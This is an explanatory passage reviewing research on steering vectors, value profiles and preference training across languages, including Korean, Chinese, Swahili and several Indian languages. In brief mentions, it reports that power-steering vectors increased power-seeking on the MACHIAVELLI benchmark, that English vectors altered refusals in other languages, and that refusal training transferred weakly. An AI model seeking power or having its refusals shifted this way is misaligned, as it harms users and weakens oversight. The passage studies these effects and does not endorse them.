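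They then removed from each prompted vector its component along the intrinsic vector for the same value. The remainder raised the English scores by 1.31 points, about half the original gain, and the Korean scores by 1.96, the full original gain. So in Korean the vector worked just as well without its overlap with the model's own way of expressing the value. This may be because the vector made the model more agreeable. A model that answers "very much like me" to every portrait would score high on whichever value the researchers were steering, and they could detect the problem only by checking the scores for the other nine values.

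General agreeableness can't explain everything, though, because one test had no portraits to agree with. Han and colleagues wrote 2,973 dilemmas in which values conflict, had them translated, and asked GPT-4o-mini whether the steered or the unsteered answer expressed the target value more strongly. They describe the loss outside English as moderate.

Intrinsic vectors also produced more varied advice than prompted vectors in all five languages, by a simple measure of repeated word pairs. Prompted vectors tended to produce obvious words for the value, such as "success" for achievement. For written answers in Korean, intrinsic vectors had the larger gain as well.

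### The same vectors in weaker models

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are much less reassuring. This table shows the gains from its prompted vectors at two strengths:

| Test and strength | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, 2 | 1.73 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 2.12 | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire, 4 | 1.02 | −1.71 | 1.33 | 1.81 | −1.10 |
| Written answers, 2 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.42 | 0.76 |
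| Written answers, 4 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 0.73 |

At strength 4, the vectors lowered the Chinese and Korean questionnaire scores for the values they were supposed to strengthen, but the written answers in both languages still moved in the intended direction. Such strong steering therefore probably interfered with the model's ability to choose a sensible rating rather than reversing its values. This interference probably began at a lower strength in Chinese and Korean than in Spanish or French.

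Korean retention at strength 2 is 25% on the questionnaire and 169% in the written answers. The 169% is relative to an English gain of only 0.45, so it isn't good evidence that the vectors work better in Korean.

Steering worked even less well in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is about a fifth the size of the main model. At strength 2, its prompted vectors raised questionnaire scores by 0.65 in English and 0.66 in French, but lowered them by 0.10 in Spanish, 0.50 in Chinese and 1.59 in Korean. All the models in these tests are small by current standards. It seems plausible that larger ones would tolerate steering better in more languages, but these results can't confirm it.

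The better results for the larger Qwen model have a different weakness, a possible ceiling effect. In one check at strength 5, its prompted vectors raised the average PVQ score from 2.92 to 5.76, out of a maximum of 6. If the English scores were also that close to the maximum at strength 4, the results overstate retention in the other languages.

Han and colleagues found that values with higher baselines gained less from steering, with a correlation of −0.74 for prompted vectors and −0.66 for intrinsic ones across several models. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which scores that start high have less room to rise. But some of the correlation is arithmetic, because the gain is measured from the baseline, so an error that raises the baseline also lowers the gain.

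### Chinese vectors and twelve official values

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu and colleagues steer models towards the twelve "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, which the paper calls Chinese Social Values. Four concern the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness).

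Their dataset, C-Voices, has 86,400 dilemmas, 14,400 in each of six languages. Each pairs an action that upholds one of the twelve values with an action that doesn't. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the dilemmas in Chinese, using topics from the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. Two graduate students removed unsuitable items, and five others each checked the translations into one language.

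The steering vectors are again differences in means, but Xu and colleagues scale them all to the same length and add them at the half of the model's layers where the two groups of answers are furthest apart. They steer only when the activations already point slightly in the direction of the value, so that unrelated conversations aren't affected.

In one test, vectors taken from the Chinese dilemmas raised the scores in all five of the other languages where they were applied, including French and Vietnamese. This is good evidence that vectors can work across languages when the source language isn't English. But the test didn't compare them with vectors taken from each of those five languages, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was lost in the transfer.

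The main results cover four models in four languages. The models rated how much the value-aligned action resembled their own choice, and the ratings appear as scores out of 100. The table gives the averages over the twelve values before and after steering, and the last column the gap between the highest and lowest language:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
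| Mistral-7B | 63.6 → 83.4 | 88.1 → 91.6 | 79.6 → 89.8 | 91.4 → 93.2 | 27.8 → 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 → 92.0 | 88.5 → 92.6 | 87.0 → 92.5 | 81.7 → 99.8 | 6.8 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 → 94.6 | 93.7 → 96.9 | 90.2 → 96.1 | 89.6 → 96.2 | 4.7 → 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 → 91.5 | 89.0 → 90.8 | 91.8 → 92.1 | 87.3 → 87.8 | 4.4 → 4.3 |

Xu and colleagues do not state which language's vectors produced these figures. They may have used the Chinese vectors throughout or a separate set for each language, so retention cannot be calculated. The figures can only show whether the languages became more alike.

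Steering vectors taken from one language clearly worked in others for Mistral-7B. The model's default ratings differed a great deal between languages. In one dilemma, a county governor pushes ahead with a tourist resort in the name of local freedom, despite the damage to nature. The model rated this 0 out of 4 in Chinese and 4 out of 4 in Russian. Steering raised its average most in Chinese, where it had been lowest, which reduces the variance between languages. A ceiling at 100 would produce the same pattern, but it isn't the whole explanation, because the vectors closed 54% of the distance to 100 in Chinese and only 21% in Russian.

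Llama's range widened only because of Russian. Across the other three languages, it shrank from 1.5 points to 0.6. The Russian figures are suspicious, because another steering method in the same comparison reportedly raised Llama's score by 24.7 points from 81.7, which would make it 106.4 out of 100. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, so the widening may be an error.

Xu and colleagues also measured the "support rate", the probability that a model picks the value-aligned action over the alternative. The caption of their detailed results table for Qwen3-8B calls the figures ratings, but the averages match the support rates in the text, so the caption appears to be a mistake. With steering, the average support rate rose from 62.6 to 68.2 in Chinese and from 61.7 to 71.0 in Japanese. The range across the four languages grew from 1.0 to 2.8 points, while the range of the same model's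 ratings fell by half. Steering therefore made Qwen3-8B more consistent across languages when it rated one action, but less consistent when it chose between two.

The differences between languages are also much larger for single values than for the averages. Before steering, support rates for the rule of law were within 3.7 points of each other. Afterwards, they ranged from 73.1 in English to 93.5 in Japanese. For freedom, the vector lowered the rate by 0.2 points in Chinese but raised it by 5.6 points in Russian. A user who asked for a profile based on these two values would get a noticeably different balance between them depending on the language.

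### What the dilemmas reward

The dilemmas limit what these gains can show. The alternatives to the official values include nepotism, abuse of power, "laziness in governance" and extreme individualism. Few models would recommend any of these, which explains why most ratings were already near 90 before steering. A choice between independence and family duty is different because both are respectable.

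Xu and colleagues also took the vectors and the tests from the same collection, using 12,000 dilemmas to compute the vectors and keeping 2,400 for testing, all written by DeepSeek. If DeepSeek describes good and bad conduct in recognisably different styles, the vectors could capture the style as well as the value. Translation would probably preserve much of that difference, so a vector could work in Japanese without representing the value very well. In the rating task, the models saw only the value-aligned action, so anything that made them more agreeable would have raised their scores.

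Two tests with other material partly address this objection. The vectors improved written answers to 371 questions from FLAMES, a Chinese safety benchmark, and raised accuracy for five of seven values on ValuePrism, an English one. But each benchmark is in a single language, so the results are evidence that the vectors work but don't test whether they transfer between languages.

### Effects on other values

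Strengthening one value usually changes others too. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) measured this for a 20-value version of Schwartz's circle. They steered a model towards each value in turn and tested it on the other 19. They also checked whether vectors for neighbouring values pointed in similar directions and vectors for opposite values pointed in different directions, as Schwartz's theory predicts.

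When the vectors were computed as a difference in means, the similarities between them followed the circle moderately well. Their rank correlation with the theory was 0.46 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, where 1 would be a perfect match. Vectors found by trial and correction, with the desired answers rewarded directly, had correlations between 0.03 and 0.12, which could easily be chance. They strengthened the target value about as well as the difference in means did, but their effects on other values were harder to predict.

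A self-direction vector that follows the circle should also weaken conformity, which helps when a profile leaves conformity out. But the correlation fell to 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version of the model, the kind people chat with. Abootorabi and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds in other languages. If it is weaker in Korean, the same vector could strengthen self-direction equally in Korean and English but reduce conformity only in English.

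Combining vectors can weaken their effects. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method would give the user in the example vectors for self-direction and security, two values on opposite sides of the circle. If the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of −0.5, their sum pushes the model towards each value only half as strongly as that value's own vector would, since 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Neither Han and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested combined vectors across languages.

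Some steering vectors also change a model's behaviour outside questionnaires. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of power-seeking and unethical behaviour, Han and colleagues' power vectors increased power-seeking by 7–11%, and their benevolence vectors reduced it by about 3%. A developer who adds a vector in many languages should therefore check the model's general behaviour in each language, as well as its scores on the target value.

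### Vectors for a culture

Steering can also have the same effect as stating the cultural context in the prompt. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) first asked models questions whose answers depend on the place, such as whether George or Sergey is the more common name "here". Models often gave the American answer even when the question was in Russian, but did better when the prompt added that the user lived in Russia. For Gemma2-9b-it, the performance gap between prompts with and without this kind of context averaged 35 percentage points across the languages tested.

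Veselovsky and colleagues made steering vectors for the same model by averaging its activations over two sets of matching prompts, for example with and without the sentence about where the user lives, and subtracting one average from the other. The vectors worked in more than one language and carried over from one task to another, such as from a person's name to their city of origin. The steered answers were also more varied and less stereotyped than answers to prompts that named the country.

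This shows that a model can hold cultural information in a form that isn't tied to one language. It doesn't follow that a value profile would also carry over, because knowing which names are common in Russia requires facts, not a ranking of priorities.

In some comparisons, they deliberately kept the language in the vector by pairing each English prompt with its translation. The language part doesn't cancel in these pairs, so the vector contains both the language and whatever culture comes with it. That makes sense for adapting answers to a place, but it would be a fault in a value profile.

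They also found preliminary evidence for a universal vector that moves answers towards the culture of the prompt's language. The same vector would then affect answers to Turkish and Bengali questions differently. If a value vector had a component in this direction, it would partly pull Korean answers towards whatever the model associates with Korea, even when the user had asked for the opposite.

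### Setting the strength for each language

A steering strength that suits one language may be too weak or too strong in another. Han and colleagues used a strength of 4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in all five languages because it was the highest that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by less than five points. Xu and colleagues varied the strength only in Chinese, saw scores drop sharply above 1, and then used 1 in every language. The two numbers aren't comparable because Xu and colleagues scale their vectors to a standard length. Settings chosen in one language tend to favour it, so better settings might improve retention.

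*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) shows that a setting chosen using English can be unsuitable for other languages. The paper studies a direction that separates a model's normal behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when it plays a character. An existing safety method raises the activations along this direction whenever they fall below a threshold, which its developers set using English. In Qwen3-32B, the model's normal state was above this threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so the method would interfere with ordinary conversations in every language tested except English.

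In their own steering tests, Yoo and colleagues scaled the steering strength to the average length of each language's activations. If English activations had an average length of 100 and Korean ones 80, a strength of 4 in English would become 3.2 in Korean, so the vector would have the same size relative to the activations in both languages. This corrects for differences in scale but not in direction, which they found also varied between languages.

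Another approach is to adjust the strength for each language until the gain is the same in all of them. If a strength of 4 raises self-direction by 1.2 points in English and 0.9 in Korean, and the effect is proportional to the strength, Korean needs a strength of 4 × 1.2/0.9 ≈ 5.3. Han and colleagues found that the effect grew steadily with the strength for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, doubling the strength turned a small Korean gain on the questionnaire into a loss, so raising the strength by this calculation would have made the result worse.

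A developer therefore has to try several strengths in each language. Kirtane and Huang used a sound procedure, choosing the layer and strength for each language on one set of questions and measuring the results on another. If no setting helped, they left the model unsteered, as they did for mathematics in Japanese. For value profiles, the trial questions should include written dilemmas, since ratings can collapse while written answers are still improving. Checking the model's fluency and general knowledge in each language would show when the steering is too strong.

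Tuning also changes what retention means. If a developer picks the Korean strength to match the English gain, retention will be close to 100% by design. The strength needed in Korean and the effects on other values and writing quality are then better indicators of how well the vector carried over.

If no strength works well, the direction itself may be the problem, and averaging vectors from several languages could help. Each vector contains the general part v plus a part specific to its language. Averaging over n languages keeps v and, if the specific parts are unrelated, shrinks their contribution to about 1/√n of its length in a single vector. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested this idea for positive and negative sentiment in 11 languages. Directions from several languages worked better than English-only ones, mainly in languages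 with moderate or small amounts of training data.

*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) used vectors from one language to make models write more figuratively in another. The share of texts with the intended kind of figurative language rose from 12.1% to 20.4% on average. The study also found that how well a language's vectors worked in other languages was separate from how well that language responded to steering. For the family-business question, this suggests extracting self-direction vectors from both English and Korean advice, then testing each vector and their average in both languages.

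## Is control weaker in languages with little training data?

The experiments on steering towards values used languages with plenty of text online, such as French, Russian and Korean. It seems natural to expect an assigned profile to work less well in a language like Swahili, because models have seen much less of it. Suppose a user sets the same profile as before, with their own choices ahead of tradition, and asks about the family business in Swahili. The profile could lose force in three ways:

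- The model misinterprets the profile or the question because its Swahili is poor.
- The model represents the value differently in Swahili, so a vector taken from English text changes its activations in the wrong direction.
- The model interprets everything correctly but follows instructions of any kind less reliably in Swahili.

Keeping the profile in English might prevent the model from misinterpreting it, and a vector taken from Swahili text might correct the direction, but neither would help much if the model tends to fail to follow instructions. There is some evidence on all three problems, but it comes from role-play, moral judgments and formatting tasks. None of the studies described here assigns a value profile and measures its effect in a language with as little training data as Swahili.

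### Which languages have little data?

Yoo and colleagues sort languages by their share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Languages with more than 1% of the pages are high-resource, those with 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and the rest are low-resource. Korean and Hindi are medium-resource, and Swahili, Tamil and Urdu are low-resource.

Other researchers classify languages differently. *XIFBench* (2025), a test of instruction-following in six languages, counts Hindi as low-resource, while *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls it high-resource compared with other Indian languages. A good result in Hindi could therefore count for or against the claim that control is weaker in low-resource languages, depending on whose label we use, so it is safer to look at individual languages.

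A language's share of the web is also only a rough guide to its share of a model's training data, which most developers don't publish. The published figures for the older BLOOMZ models are 30% for English, 0.5% for Tamil, 0.015% for Swahili and 0.00007% for Chichewa, a language of Malawi and its neighbours.

### Value concepts in sixteen languages

Those figures come from *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the first study to look for values inside models in many languages. It covered seven concepts: commonsense morality, deontology (acting from duty), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. None of them is a Schwartz value. The models came from the LLaMA2, Qwen and BLOOMZ families and are now mainly of historical interest.

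Xu and colleagues made a vector for each concept in each of 16 languages by the usual subtraction of averages. They then tested whether the vector could recognise the concept in new pairs of texts, such as a true and a false answer to the same question. If r₊ and r₋ are the activations for the positive and the negative text, the vector v gets the pair right when

v · r₊ > v · r₋

The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results, so it is larger for activations that point further in the vector's direction. Guessing would get half the pairs right. Even the smallest BLOOMZ model got more than 65% of pairs right in every language in its training data, including Chichewa, and the 7-billion-parameter version exceeded 81% in ten of its twelve languages. These figures are slightly high because they come from whichever layer did best.

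So the models had some representation of these concepts even in languages they had barely seen. To find out whether it was the same one in each language, Xu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of the vectors:

cos(v₁, v₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| × |v₂|)

Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the similarity depend only on their directions. Similarity was highest in the middle layers and lower near the input and output, where activations depend more on the particular words of a language.

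In BLOOMZ, the vectors for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the four languages with the least training data, were the least similar to those of other languages. Poor translation could have contributed, since Google Translate produced all the non-English texts and presumably made more errors in these four. But the Tamil and Telugu vectors were very similar to each other, as were the Swahili and Chichewa vectors, and the languages in each pair belong to the same family. Random translation errors would have made those pairs dissimilar too.

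The pattern was different in LLaMA2, whose training data was about 90% English. There, the other languages resembled one another more than they resembled English. If English dominates the training data enough, a vector from English may therefore be a poor match even for a language with a fair amount of data.

### Transfer in one direction

Xu and colleagues also used the vector from one language to recognise the concept in another. They counted a transfer as successful if the vector did at least as well as the second language's own. In LLaMA2 and Qwen, transfer worked mainly from high-resource to low-resource languages. In BLOOMZ, which had a more even mixture of training data, it mostly worked in both directions, except for the languages with the least data. In a further experiment, English vectors could also influence whether LLaMA2 refused requests in other languages, though Tamil, Telugu,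 Swahili and Chichewa were not among them.

Some of this asymmetry comes from how success is defined. Suppose the English vector recognises 90% of English pairs, the Swahili vector recognises 75% of Swahili pairs, and each recognises 80% of the other language's pairs. Transfer to Swahili then counts as a success and transfer to English as a failure, although both vectors scored 80%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but report that differences in accuracy don't fully determine which transfers succeed.

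If the asymmetry is real, it favors most assigned profiles, because profiles are usually written in English. It would disadvantage users who write their profile in Swahili and then ask questions in English.

An English vector can work for recognition in a language whose own vector points in a different direction, because it only has to rank the positive text above the negative one. It can do that even when it points well away from the best direction. Steering is more demanding, because any part of the vector that points the wrong way also changes the activations.

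### The same role in 31 languages

The best recent evidence on representation comes from Yoo and colleagues, who studied the assistant direction in Qwen3-32B. This direction separates the model's normal answers from role-play and doesn't represent any one value. They extracted it in 31 languages by having the model play 30 roles, such as a shaman or a soldier, and answer 50 questions, such as how to keep up friendships.

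| Resource level | Average similarity to the English direction | Answers fully in role |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.85 | 82% |
| Medium | 0.78 | 68% |
| Low | 0.58 | 38% |

Spanish was closest to English, with a similarity of 0.911, and Swahili was furthest, at 0.378. Random error can't explain the Swahili result. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969 to each other, and two in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886. If the two languages shared one direction and differed only by random error, their similarity would be about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93.

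If only the Swahili direction affected the model's Swahili answers, an English vector would push the model 38% as far as a Swahili vector of the same length. The equivalent figure for Spanish would be 91%. The English vector could push the model further than 38% in Swahili, because the English direction may have some effect of its own there.

The amount of training data explains only part of the difference between languages. Chinese has a large share of the web and probably an even larger share of Qwen's training data, yet its similarity to English was only 0.62, the lowest of any high-resource language. The rank correlation between the amount of data and similarity was about as strong in Gemma 2 27B (0.83) as in Qwen (0.77), but weaker in Llama 3.3 70B (0.48).

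According to Yoo and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kim and Kang also found that transfer was uneven, with vectors for an "evil" persona transferring better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the other way round.

The drop in fully in-role answers from 82% to 38% is more directly relevant to control, because a role is an instruction about how to behave. Part of the drop may come from errors in translation and grading. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the roles and questions, no native speakers checked the translations, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer was in role. Both models probably make more mistakes in Burmese than in German. The role and the question were always in the same language, so the figures can't show whether an English role description would have worked better with a Burmese question.

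### Misinterpreted personas

*Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) translated only the text that assigned the model a role and kept the test questions in English. Llama3-8B correctly answered 52.4% of the questions in MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, when the role was in English, but only 24.9% when it was in Khmer. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options.

A model that ignored the Khmer text should still have scored about 50%, so the unfamiliar text evidently disrupted the whole answer and didn't just fail to give the model its role. According to the paper, mixing two languages in one prompt may be part of the cause. For a small model with poor Khmer, translating a value profile into Khmer could be worse than leaving it in English.

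The paper also combined role prompts in several languages, which usually led to higher accuracy than repeating the same prompt in one language to a similar length. This lends some support to giving a profile in two languages at once, although accuracy on test questions is weak evidence of adherence to values.

*Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) comes closer to testing a profile that has to shape a whole conversation. It took English personas with a set severity of depression, changed their nationality and language, and generated dialogues. The intended severity was harder to recognise in Bengali and Hindi than in English, particularly when the model that wrote the dialogue had only 8 billion parameters. The steeper decline for small models suggests that the dialogues were partly at fault, because a judge with weak Bengali would misjudge the larger models' dialogues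 as well.

How closely two languages are related may matter as much as the amount of data. *One Instruction Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested embedding models, which convert texts to lists of numbers so that texts with related meanings end up close together. The models had to match personas with suitable instructions in another Indian language. The leading model's first choice was right 19% of the time when the starting text was in Assamese, and 22% when it was in Hindi. Accuracy was higher for Hindi paired with Marathi (27.9%) than for Hindi paired with Tamil (21.2%). Marathi and Tamil are both low-resource by Yoo and colleagues' measure, but Marathi shares a script and a language family with Hindi. A developer who needs a profile to work in Marathi might therefore benefit from trying Hindi as a source language alongside English.

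### Recognising a value is different from expressing it

A model that can't tell which values an Urdu text promotes would struggle to apply a value profile in Urdu. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* with X-Value, a benchmark of 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages on public issues such as migration and religious freedom. Native speakers labelled the values in each answer appropriate or inappropriate, and the researchers tested whether ten leading models gave the same labels.

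GPT-5.2, when given only a definition, agreed with the labels on 83.1% of the Spanish items and 56.7% of the Chinese ones. This 26-point gap was the largest for any model, but a shortage of data doesn't explain it, since Chinese has plenty. Urdu is the only one of the 14 languages that Yoo and colleagues would call low-resource. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% in Urdu, three points above its average for all languages, and eight of the ten models scored above their own averages in Urdu.

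Chen and colleagues then gave the models a rubric, based on the annotators' guidelines, that listed the checks an answer had to pass. This cut GPT-5.2's gap to 15 points. Chinese went from its worst language to its best, at 79.1%, and Urdu became the worst, at 63.6%. The gap between languages shrank for seven of the models and grew for the other three. The rubric raised the ten models' average accuracy by about eight points across all languages but by less than two in Urdu. Perhaps the models had more trouble applying a long list of instructions to Urdu text.

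The gap between languages could also come from differences in the share of inappropriate answers, rather than from language ability. Without the rubric, GPT-5.2 passed 92% of the appropriate answers but caught only 58% of the inappropriate ones. With the rubric, where a single failed check was enough to reject an answer, it passed 37% and caught 95%. If half the items in one language were inappropriate and 80% in another, a model with these same rates in both languages would score 75% and 65% without the rubric, and 66% and 83% with it. The items in X-Value are not translations of each other, so such differences could account for much of the gap, and for the reversal.

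Even perfect recognition wouldn't guarantee control. A model could correctly identify Swahili advice as favouring family duty, and still favour family duty in its own advice after the user has asked it to favour independence. Han and colleagues found a similar difference inside a model, where the best direction for recognising a value was not the best for steering towards it. X-Value also tests judgements of whether an answer is acceptable, not whether it puts self-direction before tradition. Low scores in a language would be a reason to doubt that a profile works there, but high scores are weak evidence that it does.

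### Following instructions of any kind

There is more evidence on whether models follow simple instructions, such as writing three paragraphs or including a certain word. A program can check the result in any language, which avoids relying on unreliable judges. Jayakumar and colleagues gave models 321 matching prompts in English and 14 Indian languages. Native speakers checked the translations. A response counted as correct only if it met every requirement in the prompt.

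| Model | English | Average of 14 Indian languages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 90.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.9% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 76.1% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 72.0% | 79% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 77.3% | 38.8% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6% | 38.2% | 47% |

Every model did worse in the Indian languages, so the basic claim of weaker control holds here. GPT-5's score dropped by six points, which roughly doubled the share of prompts it failed, from 5% to 11%. Its scores in the Indian languages ranged from 80.4% in Sanskrit to 92.8% in Hindi.

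The models were good at formatting and had most trouble using exact words and switching languages. When a Hindi prompt asked for an answer in English, for instance, many continued in Hindi or ignored the rules on capital letters. A value profile doesn't depend on exact words, so it may hold up better than these averages suggest. But a program can't check a value profile, and a model can neglect a priority without a visible mistake.

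In the Qwen3 family, letting the model reason before it answered raised accuracy by roughly five to eight points and narrowed the gap with English at nearly every model size.

*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark that also covered African languages, reports a gap of 25 to 35 points between high-resource and low-resource languages, but its detailed scores show generally smaller gaps for the best models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.3% in English, 81.3% in Swahili, 80.2% in Nepali and 62.3% in Yoruba, so its gap reached 25 points only in Yoruba. It did better in Swahili than in Polish (74.5%), which has far more text online. Nearly all the stronger models scored low in Polish, so the Polish test may have been harder or faulty. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.4% in English, 32.0% in Swahili and 16.3% in Yoruba.

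Translation accounts for some of the Yoruba gap in tests that rely on it. Zeng and colleagues compared machine-translated prompts with versions people had adapted to the language, and the machine-translated prompts understated Claude's accuracy in Yoruba by 7.1%.

*IFMTBench* (2026) isolates the language of the instruction better than either benchmark. It varied only that language, across seven languages, while the task was always translation between the same two languages. The gap between the best and worst instruction language was 26.9% for the small Qwen3.5 0.8B and at most 3.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the instructions combined several requirements, the gap doubled to 53.8% for Qwen but fell to 1.2% for Gemini. A value profile also combines several requirements, so changing the language might weaken a small model's adherence to a full profile more than tests of one value suggest.

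### The language or the model?

In these tests, the choice of model often matters more than the choice of language. GPT-5 followed instructions in Sanskrit about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did in English. That comparison is lopsided, since one is a leading commercial model and the other a small free one, but models of similar size also differ. Gemma 3 27B was 37 points ahead of Aya Expanse 32B in the Indian languages and 11 points ahead in English. Aya's developers built it to be multilingual, so a model described that way won't necessarily follow instructions better in these languages.

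In the results on values or cultures, control is not consistently weaker in languages with less data. Cultural framing carried over better to Hindi than to Japanese, although Japanese has more text online. English value vectors kept less of their effect on Qwen's questionnaire scores in Chinese than in Korean. But all these languages have at least a moderate amount of data, so we can't tell from these results what happens in Yoruba or Khmer.

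Plausibly, more data makes little difference once a model handles a language well, and control deteriorates quickly below that point. That point would depend on the model. Swahili seems to have been above it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below it for Llama 3.1 8B, at least for simple instructions. If so, the label "low-resource" is a poor predictor by itself, and a developer learns more from how well the particular model handles ordinary instructions in the language. Anthropic's suggestion that training for consistent values works better in languages with abundant data could also be right, because a model could follow formatting rules perfectly in Swahili and still have received little training on values in that language.

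Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same dilemmas in English, Swahili and Yoruba, with and without the profile, and having native speakers score the advice. As with Korean, comparing an English profile with its Swahili translation would help show whether the model misinterprets the Swahili text, and comparing the English and Swahili vectors would help show whether it represents the value differently.

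Adding a simple formatting rule to the same prompts would test how reliably the model follows instructions in each language. If it follows the rule as often in Swahili as in English, but self-direction rises only half as much in Swahili, a general weakness in following instructions can't be the main cause of the smaller rise.

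## Do values trained in one language carry over to others?

A developer can also train a profile into the model's weights. The user in the family-business example would then need no instruction in the prompt, because the model would already lean towards self-direction when it received the Korean text. The training data would probably be in English, as most datasets about values are (*VALUEFLOW*, 2026), and these datasets mostly reflect Western ideas of what those values mean.

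Training a model in English almost certainly has some effect on its behavior in Korean, because the model uses the same weights for both languages. How much of the effect carries over is less clear. None of the studies below trains a model on a profile of several named values and then measures that profile in another language. The closest evidence comes from studies of political leanings, personality traits and cultural adaptation. The best explanation of how training effects carry over between languages comes from older work on toxic text.

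### Neurons that languages share

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six small models by direct preference optimization on 24,576 pairs of English texts, each pairing a toxic text with a harmless one. They then gave the models prompts that tend to provoke abuse, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 continuations of each. Before training, the smallest model, mGPT, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the prompts, and afterwards for 3.9%. For Llama3-8B, the rate fell proportionally less, from 64.2% to 20.1%, probably because Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of the weights in the larger models.

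To explain the effect, they looked at individual neurons, which are small units in each layer that respond to a pattern in the activations and make certain words more probable. Starting from English text, they found 36 neurons in mGPT, out of 196,608, that contributed to toxic output. One of these promoted words for sex in English, Spanish, Russian and several other languages. Turning down all 36 cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training also made these neurons less active in every language.

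Training can therefore change Korean answers without any Korean data, as long as Korean and the training language use the same neurons. But toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data. *Breaking mBad!* (2025), which trained models on examples instead of preferences, also found that Hindi was the least affected language in one of its tests of BLOOM-7B1.

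Li and colleagues could predict much of this pattern from how well mGPT's activations matched sentences to their English translations. Matching accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. A developer could run the same check on Korean sentences about family and work before paying for any training.

### Reusing a reward model

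Many training methods use a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers and train it to give higher-scoring ones. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models in one language and used them to improve summaries and chat answers in another. In the best case, human judges preferred the results to the original model's answers in 70% of comparisons or slightly more, where 50% would mean no improvement.

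A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to give higher scores to particular words, which the model trained with it then learns to repeat, and that this happens less when the two models are trained in different languages. For example, a Korean reward model for self-direction could have this flaw if it mainly rewarded the Korean word for freedom, and an English one might avoid it.

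The method assumes that a good answer in English is still good in translation. Wu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption for most tasks, but warn that people may judge answers differently across languages when culture matters.

The assumption nearly always holds for toxicity, because developers want less of it in every language and a model can produce less by suppressing the same few patterns everywhere. A value profile can't work by suppression alone, because good advice on the family business has to discuss the parents' wishes even when it ranks them second. Training on a value profile can also easily overshoot and give independence more weight than the user wanted, whereas no answer can be too free of insults. Finally, it has to outweigh the serious arguments for family duty in Korean text, while few texts in any language argue that an assistant should be abusive.

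Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training a model to refuse malicious requests in one language had only a limited effect in others, even Chinese.

### Political opinions in five languages

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) is the most direct test of a contested value. It trained two small models, Phi3.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B, to lean left or right, using sentences from English-language election manifestos. For the left-leaning version, the preferred response was to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones. The training used equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements, so a model couldn't succeed just by agreeing more often.

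The test consisted of 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, taken from websites that help European voters compare parties. Both models moved in the intended direction in all five languages on most of the eight policy issues. Phi3.5-3B showed no significant differences between languages after training. Llama3.1-8B showed one, on the welfare state, after being trained to lean right.

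Weeber and colleagues tested whether the level of the models' opinions differed between the five languages, not whether the gain from training did. But the models' default opinions also differed little between the languages, and if the levels are similar before and after training, the gains must be similar too. Retention was therefore probably high, though the published results don't give a figure for each language. The test used only 16 to 55 statements per issue, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

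Training to the right had a larger effect than training to the left, because the models already leaned left and had more room to move right. Even after training to the right, nearly all the models still leaned left when they wrote opinionated summaries, though less than before.

All five languages are Western and have plenty of training data. Weeber and colleagues expect languages with less data to follow English at least as closely, presumably because a model has fewer independent tendencies in them. The toxicity results suggest the opposite, since behavior changed least in the languages with the least data. Both could be true if a model trained on little Korean has only weak tendencies of its own in Korean but also represents the topic differently than in English.

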